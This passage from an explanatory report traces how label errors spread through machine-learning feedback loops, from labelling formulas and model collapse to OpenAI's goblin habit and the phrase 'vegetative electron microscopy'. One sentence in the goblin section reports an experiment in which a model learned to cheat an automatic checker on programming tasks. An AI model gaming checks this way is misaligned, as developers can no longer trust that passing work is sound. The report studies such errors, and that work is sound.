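e = c[(1 − a)h + a·o] / [1 − c·a(u − o)]

The product c·a(u − o) is the part of any extra error that remains after a round. If it is below 1, the error approaches the fixed point. If it is 1 or more, the old error does not shrink and every round adds new mistakes, so the error grows until the formula no longer applies. The table starts from an error of 5 per cent, with h = 5 per cent and a = 0.8:

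| u | o | c | c·a(u − o) | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.75 | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 6.7% | 16% | 22% |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 1.05 | 7.8% | 40% | None |

In the first row, 48 per cent of the model's mistakes return in the next round, yet the error falls to less than half that of people working alone. This happens because most wrong labels now require both the model and the reviewer to fail. Undercorrection of 0.6 is within the range that experiments have measured.

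The small amount of overcorrection in the second row raises the fixed point from 4.2 to 7.3 per cent. The effect is this large because right suggestions greatly outnumber wrong ones, so even rare overcorrections add up.

When c is 1, the loop settles below the error rate of independent labels if

o(1 − h) < h(1 − u)

For the loop to reduce error, people who review a model that is as accurate as they are must remove more errors than they introduce. The share of labels with suggestions, a, is not part of this condition, so it affects how far the loop moves from h but not in which direction.

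Error can keep growing only if the model adds error of its own. If it adds none (c is 1), the product can reach 1 only if people see a suggestion for every example and accept all of them. The next error then equals the current one, so the mistakes persist indefinitely but don't spread.

The formula treats all examples alike, which can hide a rising error rate in one group. Suppose doctors working alone mislabel 60 per cent of harmless moles with uneven borders. When they see a model's answers, they accept 95 per cent of its false alarms and change 30 per cent of its correct answers. With c = 1 and a = 0.8, the error rate on these moles settles at 75 per cent, even if the error rate on ordinary moles is falling.

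The formula also assumes that each model trains only on the latest labels. If the developer keeps the old labels and adds an equal number of new ones each round, the error moves towards the same fixed point, but more slowly. The original labels make up a shrinking share of the data.

### When training adds error

The value of c depends mainly on the pattern of the errors. A model that learns the majority label removes scattered mistakes, so c is below 1. In the experiment with handwritten digits, about 89 per cent of the labels were wrong but the network's error stayed below 10 per cent, so c was about 0.1.

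A systematic error can push c above 1. In the invented collection of 10,000 moles, the doctors repeatedly made the same mistake about uneven borders, and a 3 per cent error rate in the labels became 4 per cent in the model, so c was 1.33. With reviewers like those in the second row of the table, that value is just high enough to cause runaway growth in errors.

But c would not stay at 1.33. After one round, the model already misjudges every uneven mole, so the error can grow further only if it spreads to other kinds of mole. Runaway growth in the formula therefore means that nothing in the loop holds the error back, not that a real model will end up wrong about everything.

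### A limit on amplification

Taori and Hashimoto studied loops in which nobody checks the model's labels. Each round uses new, real examples. People label m of them and the model labels the other k. The developer then adds both sets to all the earlier data and retrains the model.

The outcome of a feedback loop depends on a property called consistent calibration. A training method is consistently calibrated to within δ if, on average, the bias of the model's labels differs by at most δ from the bias of the labels it trained on. This must hold no matter how people or models labelled the training examples. Here "bias" can be any measurable tendency, such as the share of photographs tagged "nurse".

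In the example of the healthcare workers, a model that tags everyone "nurse" is badly calibrated. A model that tags a random two thirds as nurses and the rest as doctors matches the proportions in the original tags, and keeps the share tagged "nurse" at 67 per cent in every round. But it is right only 56 per cent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), compared with 67 per cent for always answering "nurse".

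A short calculation shows how new human labels limit the bias. In the worst case, every model adds δ to the bias of its training data. Let b be the model's extra bias once the loop has settled. New human labels contribute no extra bias, and the model's labels make up k/(m + k) of the new data, so

b = [k/(m + k)] × b + δ

b = [(m + k)/m] × δ

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the extra bias never exceeds this amount, provided that the calibration error doesn't grow as the dataset does. Suppose δ is 2 percentage points:

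| Human labels per round | Model labels per round | Multiplier | Largest extra bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 1.11 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 900 | 10 | 20 points |

With no new human labels, the theorem gives no limit at all.

The theorem measures bias relative to the original human labels, so it does not account for errors already in those labels. If doctors call 60 per cent of harmless uneven moles malignant, a perfectly calibrated model will do the same. It will also reproduce random mistakes that a model choosing the majority label would remove. Choosing the majority label therefore corrects errors when the minority labels are wrong, but creates them when the minority labels are right.

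### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theorem in three simulated feedback loops. In the first, a network sorted small computer-generated pictures into ten categories, and half of the pictures showed dogs. The training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures over 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the network labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the network supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half.

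Image networks that fit all their training labels often reproduce those labels' proportions among pictures they can't easily tell apart, which probably explains the stability. The model also became 1.6 to 2.4 points more accurate because it had more data. When the researchers kept the training set at its original size, the bias grew more.

The second loop used photographs of activities such as cooking. In activities where 60 to 80 per cent of the labelled people were women, the average was about 70 per cent, but the first model labelled 90 per cent of the people female. After 16 rounds, that figure rose to 97 per cent when the model supplied 80 per cent of new labels and to 95 per cent when it supplied half. In activities where most people were men, the share labelled male rose.

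The theorem gave no useful limit in this case. With a calibration error of about 20 points, its upper limit on the female share was 110 or 170 per cent. Most of the bias appeared in the first model, before any feedback, leaving only ten points for the loop to add.

In the third loop, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences and trained on its own completions, which made up 80 per cent of the new data. The researchers compared nucleus sampling, which picks words at random from the more likely ones, with beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence as a whole. They counted quotation marks because repetitive text tended to contain many of them. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

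The rise with beam search exceeded the calculated limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can understate it, and beam search does not guarantee calibration. A low error in the first round therefore does not prove that a loop is safe.

The loop made some bad qualities worse, but not toxicity. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5 per cent with nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5 per cent with beam search. In the original human text, the share was 23 per cent. Beam search output was already less toxic than the human text at the start, and the loop widened the gap.

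Training GPT-2 five times as long made it imitate its data more closely, and with beam search, the final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the longer training also made the model far worse at predicting new text, so the result is more useful as evidence for the explanation than as a practical remedy.

### How model collapse differs

Model collapse is the loss of rare cases when models train on text or images that earlier models produced. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2024. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) summarises this and related work as showing that outputs sometimes drift towards the most likely ones while rare ones disappear.

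Suppose one in 1,000 mole photographs shows a rare kind of mole, and each new model trains on only 1,000 images from the previous one. The chance that a given set contains no mole of that kind is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If one set lacks it, later models have no examples to learn it from. This can happen even when every label is correct. A labelling error can also spread through a loop like Taori and Hashimoto's when every photograph is real and the collection stays as varied as before.

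Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the damage depends on discarding the real data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that keeping real data as model output accumulates can hold the error on test data within a limit. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on model output, and a sufficiently high share of real data as critical for stability.

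Recent papers seem to contradict one another about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome fundamentally. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that a model can stop improving when as little as 0.1 per cent of its training data is model output.

Both can be true, because a model whose error stays within a limit may still fail to improve as it receives more data. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a model doing much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. By this definition, a stable loop can still collapse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) mentions a count that found eight definitions in use.

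Proofs that collapse is inevitable also say little about how soon it comes. *The Deterministic Horizon* considers bell-shaped distributions and models trained only on the previous model's output. It proves that after T generations the distance from the original distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, is on average at least

1 − exp(−T²d / (128πn))

where n is the number of examples per generation and d is the effective number of dimensions. With one dimension and 1,000 examples, this guarantees a distance of only 0.0002 after 10 generations, and it takes about 630 to reach 0.63. The real damage can be larger and come earlier, since this is only a minimum.

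Average scores can also conceal harm to particular skills or groups. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated model output and tested it on school mathematics. Skills that were already strong could improve further while weak ones deteriorated. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper, argues that languages and communities with little data are most at risk, because model output can easily outnumber the few real examples. Rare groups are vulnerable to labelling errors for the same reason.

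### Predictions that become true

In some loops, a wrong prediction changes the event that the label records. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts a death, doctors may stop trying to cure the patient and provide only palliative care. If the patient then dies, the record of the death is accurate, so checking the labels against the facts would find no error, yet the next model learns that such patients die.

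One simulation used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10 per cent of which ended in death. Whenever the model predicted death for a survivor and the simulated doctor trusted it, the simulation changed the label to "died". At the start, the model raised false alarms for 20 per cent of survivors. When doctors trusted every prediction, this rate rose with each update.

AUC, a common measure of performance, barely changed. It is the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but the risk threshold for predicting death had become too low. After each update, the researchers had reset the threshold to give false alarms for 20 per cent of survivors in the collected data. The data now listed many earlier false alarms as deaths, so these no longer counted as mistakes.

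The false alarm rate rose fastest when the model learned only from the latest batch of records, and more slowly when it trained on all the data, including the original records. Retraining on the past year alone was among the worst methods in the simulated loop, although earlier research had recommended it because it adapts quickly to changes such as new hospital software.

The false alarm rate also rose more slowly when doctors trusted the model less. In one test, doctors' trust fell as the model's false alarm rate on the original records went up. This worked for one type of model but failed for another, whose false alarm rate fell on the original records while rising on new patients. Discarding the records of all new patients for whom the model had predicted death worked almost as well as removing only the wrong labels.

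Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. It shows how such a loop would develop, but not how often real doctors withdraw treatment because of a prediction.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* points out that successful treatment can also make a correct prediction look wrong. If a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to die without treatment and doctors save the patient, the record shows that the patient survived. A new model trained on such records may learn that similar patients are not in danger and stop giving the warnings that led to their treatment.

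### A simulated loop that removed random errors

Large particle physics experiments employ people called shifters to check plots of detector data for signs of a malfunction. *Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments* (Jullian Parra, Del Pianta Pérez and colleagues, 2024) simulated shifters who gave the wrong label at random 30 per cent of the time. An algorithm that learned from 2,000 of these labels exceeded the shifters' 70 per cent accuracy.

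The researchers then let the shifters see the algorithm's answer before they decided. The more confident the algorithm was, the more likely the shifters were to follow it. The algorithm still ended up more accurate than 70 per cent, although it had trained partly on its own earlier answers.

Under the formula, this can work when c is below 1. The shifters' errors were random, so training removed many of them and kept c below 1. The algorithm's suggestions then became better than the shifters' judgements. But if the shifters had always followed those suggestions, their labels would have contained no new information and the algorithm would have stopped improving.

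The simulation did not include mistakes that shifters share. Jullian Parra and colleagues call these the main challenge for real use, and propose that detector experts regularly check what the algorithm has learned to classify as normal.

### People who learn a model's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence from real people, in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.08 per cent of the time.

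The researchers trained an image network on these 5,000 judgements and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. It answered "more sad" 65.33 per cent of the time. To find out why the bias had grown, they trained the network on other sets of labels. The table gives the bias as the number of percentage points by which "more sad" answers exceed 50 per cent:

| Training labels | Share correct | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network |
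|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| True answers with a small bias | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers with a small bias | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The network could predict labels that closely matched the faces by learning to read expressions. Random labels had no relation to the faces, so the best strategy was to answer "more sad" every time. People's labels fell between these extremes. The cause is the same as in the nurse example.

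The network trained on people's judgements was wrong 34 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the people themselves, but its bias was five times as large as theirs. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement.

Another 50 people then worked with this network. In each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Before they worked with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While they worked with it, an average of 56.3 per cent of their first answers were "more sad", rising from 50.7 per cent in the first block of trials to 61.4 per cent in the last.

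Three further groups of 50 show how much of this came from the network's answers and how much from the belief that they came from an AI:

| Real source of the answers | Source named to participants | "More sad", first to last block | Changed answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 31.8% |
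| People | Person | No significant change | 11.3% |

The human partners had judged 54.8 per cent of the groups more sad, so they had much less bias to pass on than the network, which accounts for part of the difference. But people became more biased when the same human answers were labelled "AI", so their beliefs about the source also mattered.

The influence can also reduce people's errors. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After they worked with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their average estimate went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. People reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but by the researchers' measures both had influenced them equally.

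Glickman and Sharot also tested the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. After viewing such images, participants picked a white man as most likely to be a financial manager 38.2 per cent of the time, up from 32.4 per cent. Participants who viewed abstract patterns showed no such increase. The question has no correct answer, so the experiment measures a shift in judgement, not a rise in error.

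Other work supports the central finding. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that simulated AI bias amplified people's stereotypes about white men and women in several groups of participants. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after it stopped helping them. The task was easy enough for participants to do well alone, and they could have noticed the AI's errors.

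Hiding the model's answer may not be enough to make a label independent if the labeller has worked with the model before. In the face experiment, people gave their first answer before they saw the network's answer to the same faces, but they had already learned its bias from its answers to earlier faces.

In the formula, the error rate of independent labels, h, would then rise with the model's own error. If it rises by s points for each point of model error, the part of the error that remains after a round becomes

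c × [(1 − a)s + a(u − o)]

With s = 0.2, the fixed point in the second row of the first table rises from 7.3 to 8.7 per cent. Nobody has measured s in a real labelling project. The effect may fade with time, and Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to find out how long it lasts.

Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but they followed it through only one cycle. They trained a network on people's judgements, and the network changed other people's judgements, but they didn't train a second network on those changed judgements. Those labels would have been more biased than the first set, and no experiment here shows how much of the extra bias a second network would have learned.

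### Several rounds with real people

Researchers can estimate a fixed point without running a loop for many rounds if they know how well people do with models of different quality. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, recruited 1,408 people and gave each of them ten packing puzzles. Each puzzle had 18 items with different weights and values, and people had to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution exactly, so the researchers could compare every answer with it.

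Participants who worked alone reached 90.9 per cent of the best possible value on average. Others saw suggestions from one of six models. Those who saw the weakest model's suggestions, which reached 72 per cent, achieved 89.4 per cent. Those who saw the strongest model's suggestions, which reached 92 per cent, achieved 92.6 per cent.

If a company trained each new model to copy people's assisted answers perfectly, a model at 72 per cent would be followed by one at about 89 per cent. Later models would settle at around 92 per cent, where people no longer clearly improve on the model's suggestions. In this task, even a poor first model would lead to a good result.

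People's changes to the suggested solutions kept the estimate from going higher. They sometimes submitted a worse solution than the one suggested, although the screen showed the value of both. This overcorrection did more harm as the models improved. Choosing the better of the two solutions every time would have raised the fixed point. Higher bonuses made no detectable difference among people working without suggestions.

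The puzzles are a favourable case because people could compare two solutions by their totals, whereas a doctor examining a mole has no such number. Sühr and colleagues also prove that a loop can settle at a poor level of performance as well as a good one. At either level, the model and the people perform as well as each other, so a company without access to the correct answers cannot tell which level it has reached.

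The study did not run the rounds one after another, and it trained its models on the best solutions instead of people's answers. Models trained on people's answers might repeat human mistakes, which reviewers would be less likely to notice. The estimate of 92 per cent could therefore be too high for a real loop.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that ran several rounds with real people, retrained the model on their answers after each round and measured its error against an independent ground truth. Some studies come close. For example, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) had people give feedback over three rounds and told some of them that the system would learn from it. But it measured their trust and how accurate they thought the system was, not whether errors accumulated.

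*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) studied how people passed on strategies that came from an AI. Groups that included the AI at the start earned more than all-human groups over the next four generations. The experiment shows that a useful strategy can persist for several generations as people learn from one another, but it did not test what happens when a model learns from people.

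In the closest match, a 2021 study of pandemic tweets, researchers repeatedly retrained a model on each student's answers. The test included too few wrong suggestions to show whether retraining would amplify mistakes.

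## Two errors traced from origin to repetition

Two errors in widely used models left enough evidence to reconstruct much of their course outside the laboratory. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, and models from at least two companies learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names a technique that does not exist. The evidence is uneven across the five stages:

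| Stage | Goblins | "Vegetative electron microscopy" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A wrong judgement enters | Measured in a reward signal; no wrong human label identified | Misread columns found; translation error inferred |
| 2. A model absorbs it | Inferred from changes during training | Measured in the models; source of the data inferred |
| 3. The model repeats it | Measured | Measured on the original passages; missing for new texts |
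| 4. A person approves it | Missing | Editors' approval documented; use of AI by authors only supposed |
| 5. It enters the next training set | Presence measured; effect inferred | Missing |

### A reward that favoured goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's answers and asked for both to be included in a check on verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

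The creatures appeared in metaphors, so they did not make an answer false, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed. They were an error in the sense that nobody had intended the habit and it appeared where it did not fit.

Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", whose instructions were to be a playful mentor. A second analysis found that this personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Users who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games, which could explain some of the gap.

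OpenAI's next comparison avoids this problem. Among training outputs that answered the same task, the company compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited. A reward unaffected by these words would have scored those outputs higher in about half.

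The error therefore began with a flawed reward signal, not a single human label. OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from human ratings, another model or written criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether a human misjudgement came first. It also does not say how large the advantage was, although under the covariance condition even a small one can make a habit much more common.

### Goblins without the Nerdy personality

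OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy answers, yet a third of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from other responses. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" a transfer from the Nerdy training. This caution is justified, because another change in training could have raised both rates, and OpenAI reports no comparison run without the reward. Rates that rise in the same proportion can also differ greatly in size. If the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 2 to 10 per cent with the instructions and from 0.02 to 0.1 per cent without them, both rates would have risen fivefold.

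Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of spread in small open models. They fine-tuned the models on thousands of answers that all mentioned a goblin. Some models saw these answers under a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, that gave them a particular character. One such prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions. Other models had only their default settings, and some trained first under the default and then under a character prompt. The table shows how often the models later mentioned goblins:

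| Goblin training | Under the character prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Character prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Default, then character prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a character prompt alone barely changed other answers. When the model had already been trained under the default, the same training raised the habit's rate under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 per cent. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character that influences its answers in every context, and that a habit spreads when training changes this default. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four kinds of behaviour, habits stayed more confined when the model's internal activity under the training prompt was further from its activity under the default. The average correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

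These models learned from examples, whereas OpenAI's learned from rewards. Zhao and colleagues also ran a test with rewards, in which a model learned to cheat an automatic checker on programming tasks. It cheated on 50 per cent of tasks under the training prompt and on 54 per cent under a prompt that forbade cheating. But the training prompt was an ordinary instruction to an expert programmer, so the result may not hold for an eccentric personality. A habit can clearly spread beyond the setting in which a developer rewards it, but it does not always.

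### The loop through reused outputs

OpenAI thinks reusing model-written answers for fine-tuning created a feedback loop that reinforced the goblin habit. The reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became fine-tuning examples, and training on them made the words even more likely. If the examples no longer carried the Nerdy instructions, they would have taught the habit as default behaviour, which is how a habit spread most easily in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

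When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The company does not report how many of these examples came from earlier models or how much they added to the habit, so their role in the loop is an inference.

None of the steps OpenAI describes requires a person to read and approve an answer about goblins. A developer can reuse thousands of outputs without looking at most of them. Users may have liked the goblins and rated those answers favourably, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence of this.

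GPT-5.5 provides the best evidence that the habit survived from one model to the next. OpenAI started training it before finding the cause and never offered the Nerdy personality with it, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. An increase over a few models is not evidence of runaway growth, and OpenAI intervened before anyone could see where the increase would stop.

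OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 was too far along in training for these changes, so OpenAI instructed Codex, its programming tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the words but does not change the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without the instruction.

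ChatGPT still showed the habit after the explanation appeared on 29 April. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (5 May 2026) quotes ChatGPT mentioning a "spreadsheet goblin" and a "filesystem goblin" in a conversation about a presentation. One conversation cannot show how common the problem remained, but changes to future training data could not have altered a model that people were already using.

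### A technique that does not exist

A vegetative bacterium is one that is growing, as opposed to a dormant spore. Electron microscopy produces images with a beam of electrons. Scientists can use it to examine vegetative bacteria, but there is no technique called "vegetative electron microscopy".

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The pages had two columns, and the digitisation process joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other. A misread line in a language model's training text works like a wrong label, even though no labeller was involved.

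The phrase then appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a common technique, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. This is an inference, but a correction to another paper supports it. The publisher MDPI replaced the phrase there with "scanning electron microscopy", according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*.

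Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the 1950s papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of a GPT-3.5 model, the 17 most likely completions all contained it. The newer GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 still reproduced the error.

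This is good evidence that the models had learned the phrase, but weaker evidence that they would use it elsewhere, because a model can complete a memorised passage without writing the same words in a new text. A stronger test would be to ask models to describe how a researcher examined unrelated material, then count how often the phrase appeared.

Snoswell and colleagues compared what was known about different models' training data and identified Common Crawl, an enormous collection of web pages, as the "most likely vector". But GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and larger models tend to memorise more, so the data alone may not explain the difference between them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044* lists contamination from Common Crawl only as a possible cause.

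### What the tests cannot show about authors

A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper on treating wastewater and commented on it online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud, then searched for it and found more papers, most with authors from Iran. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 such papers. Magazinov suggested that an AI model had picked up the phrase from a misread 1959 article, and that a network of fraudulent authors had copied the resulting machine-written text from paper to paper.

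Snoswell and colleagues showed that models could have supplied the phrase, but not that any author got it from one. The 2017 and 2019 papers appeared before GPT-3, so the phrase in them cannot have come from GPT-3 or its successors. Later authors could have made the same translation error or copied an earlier paper. Some may have bought a manuscript from a paper mill, a business that sells fake research. Retraction Watch reports that the wastewater paper matched an advertisement offering authorship for sale. Chatbot use could explain why the phrase became more common in the 2020s, but so could translation errors, copying or paper mills. Drafts or chat records could show how the phrase got into a particular paper.

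Editors' approval of the phrase is better documented. When Retraction Watch asked the publisher Elsevier about a paper from February 2024, a spokesperson defended the wording, which the journal's editor-in-chief had accepted as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov objected that the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria, which is hardly a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction, but its first response shows that people can find a sensible meaning for a mistake once it is in print, which makes the mistake harder to remove.

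These papers may plausibly have entered a model's training data and strengthened the error, but nobody has shown that this happened. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 may instead have learned the phrase from the same digitised pages as GPT-3.

Snoswell and colleagues point out that deleting every text containing the phrase from the training data would also delete articles that explain the error, including their own. A model trained on the remaining text would probably stop producing the phrase, but it couldn't tell a user who asked where the phrase came from. Searching for the phrase can also misidentify papers as machine-written. The Problematic Paper Screener, which checks 130 million articles a week for suspicious wording, flags the phrase as a possible sign of AI use, but it would also flag an honest translation error.

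### What tracing an error requires

OpenAI published a cause for the goblin habit about five and a half months after GPT-5.1's release. The habit had lasted at least that long. Almost two and a half years passed between the chemist's comment on "vegetative electron microscopy" and the published tests of the models. By then the phrase had been in print for eight years and in language models for about five. OpenAI could change its own rewards and data, but no single organisation controls all the digitised pages, journals and models that contain the phrase.

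The two investigations needed very different access. OpenAI used records of which personality each response came from, training outputs with their scores, samples from different points in training and the fine-tuning data. Outsiders had none of this. They learned of the problem largely because people noticed the strange instruction in Codex, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* recounts.

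*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written just before OpenAI explained the habit, shows how little one could learn from the models' answers alone. Its author spent about an hour trying to make five GPT models mention goblins. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. In 50 answers about fantasy and adventure without a system prompt, the models mentioned goblins only twice. The author took this as evidence against the theory that human feedback had caused the habit, reasoning that a habit learned that way should have shown up in the tests.

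OpenAI's account traces the goblin habit to a reward, but it does not confirm that human raters liked goblins. The tests missed the habit because they used direct questions about creatures, whereas the model used creatures as metaphors for other things. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had a better sample because it could count the words in ordinary conversations. Its data showed the pattern but could not have identified the reward.

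Snoswell and colleagues could trace the phrase with much less access because it was so unusual, they could find its source, and older models were available for comparison. They also needed some luck. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* notes that they could trace the phrase to Common Crawl only because OpenAI had named that collection in its GPT-3 paper. Companies often keep such details secret for competitive reasons.

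A firmer conclusion would require a controlled comparison of two models trained alike, except that one lacked the suspected reward or text. Neither investigation reports such a comparison. Training two large models for it would be very expensive, but a developer could train two smaller ones or fine-tune two copies of the same model.

### Why the errors people notice are unusual

Both investigations started because somebody found the words strange. "Vegetative electron microscopy" has no correct use, so almost every appearance outside an article about the error is a mistake. The word "goblin" has legitimate uses, but few people expect it in a discussion of spreadsheets. A computer can also count both expressions easily. Searching for particular words would not find a false alarm about a mole, because it looks like any other diagnosis.

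Suppose models repeat 100 errors, of which 10 are odd and 90 are plausible. If people notice 80 per cent of the odd errors and 2 per cent of the plausible ones, they will find about 10 errors, 8 of them odd. Anyone who judged from the known cases would conclude that most errors are absurd and easy to recognise, when nine in ten are neither. In another well-known case that fits this pattern, Google's AI advised people to put glue on pizza, advice that 404 Media traced to a Reddit post.

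The known cases may also give a false impression of how errors behave. Sun and colleagues found that surprising texts affect a model's unrelated answers more than predictable texts do, so odd errors may spread unusually far. They may also not last as long, because people complain and developers respond. Companies are probably more willing to publish a detailed account of a harmless quirk than of a mistake that injured someone, so the more serious cases may be missing from the record.

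Snoswell and colleagues' method cannot correct for this because it starts with a phrase that someone already suspects. Shing-hon Lau, a security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Freethink the example of a code flaw that a model learns and repeats in every program it helps write. If the programs otherwise work normally, their users may have no reason to look for the flaw until an attacker exploits it.

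## Finding a wrong label and undoing its effects

A company that discovers a mole labeled with the wrong diagnosis in its training data has four problems. It has to find the other wrong labels, train its next model well despite the ones it misses, correct the models that have already learned the mistake, and stop the mistake from returning through new data. Solving one often doesn't help with the others. For example, deleting the label does not change a model that has already trained on it.

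### Confident learning

Most detectors compare each label with a model's prediction and flag strong disagreements. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out the method behind Cleanlab, the program that produced the noise estimates for HH-RLHF and other preference datasets. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into four parts, train a model on three of them and have it predict the labels of the fourth. Repeat this until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
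2. For each class, take all the examples with that label and average the probability the models gave to the class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign each example to the class whose threshold it reaches. If it reaches several, choose the most probable of them. If it reaches none, leave the example out.
4. Count the examples in a table with a row for each recorded label and a column for each assigned class. Wherever the two differ, the label is a suspected error.

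The split matters because a model that has memorised a wrong label will predict that label. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) notes that a model's predictions on its own training examples would be over-confident. The thresholds compensate for a model that gives one class higher probabilities than another overall.

Suppose a collection has only nine moles:

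| Mole | Recorded label | Predicted probability of "malignant" | Assigned class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Benign | 0.05 | Benign |
| B | Benign | 0.10 | Benign |
| C | Benign | 0.15 | Benign |
| D | Benign | 0.20 | Benign |
| E | Benign | 0.90 | Malignant |
| F | Malignant | 0.90 | Malignant |
| G | Malignant | 0.85 | Malignant |
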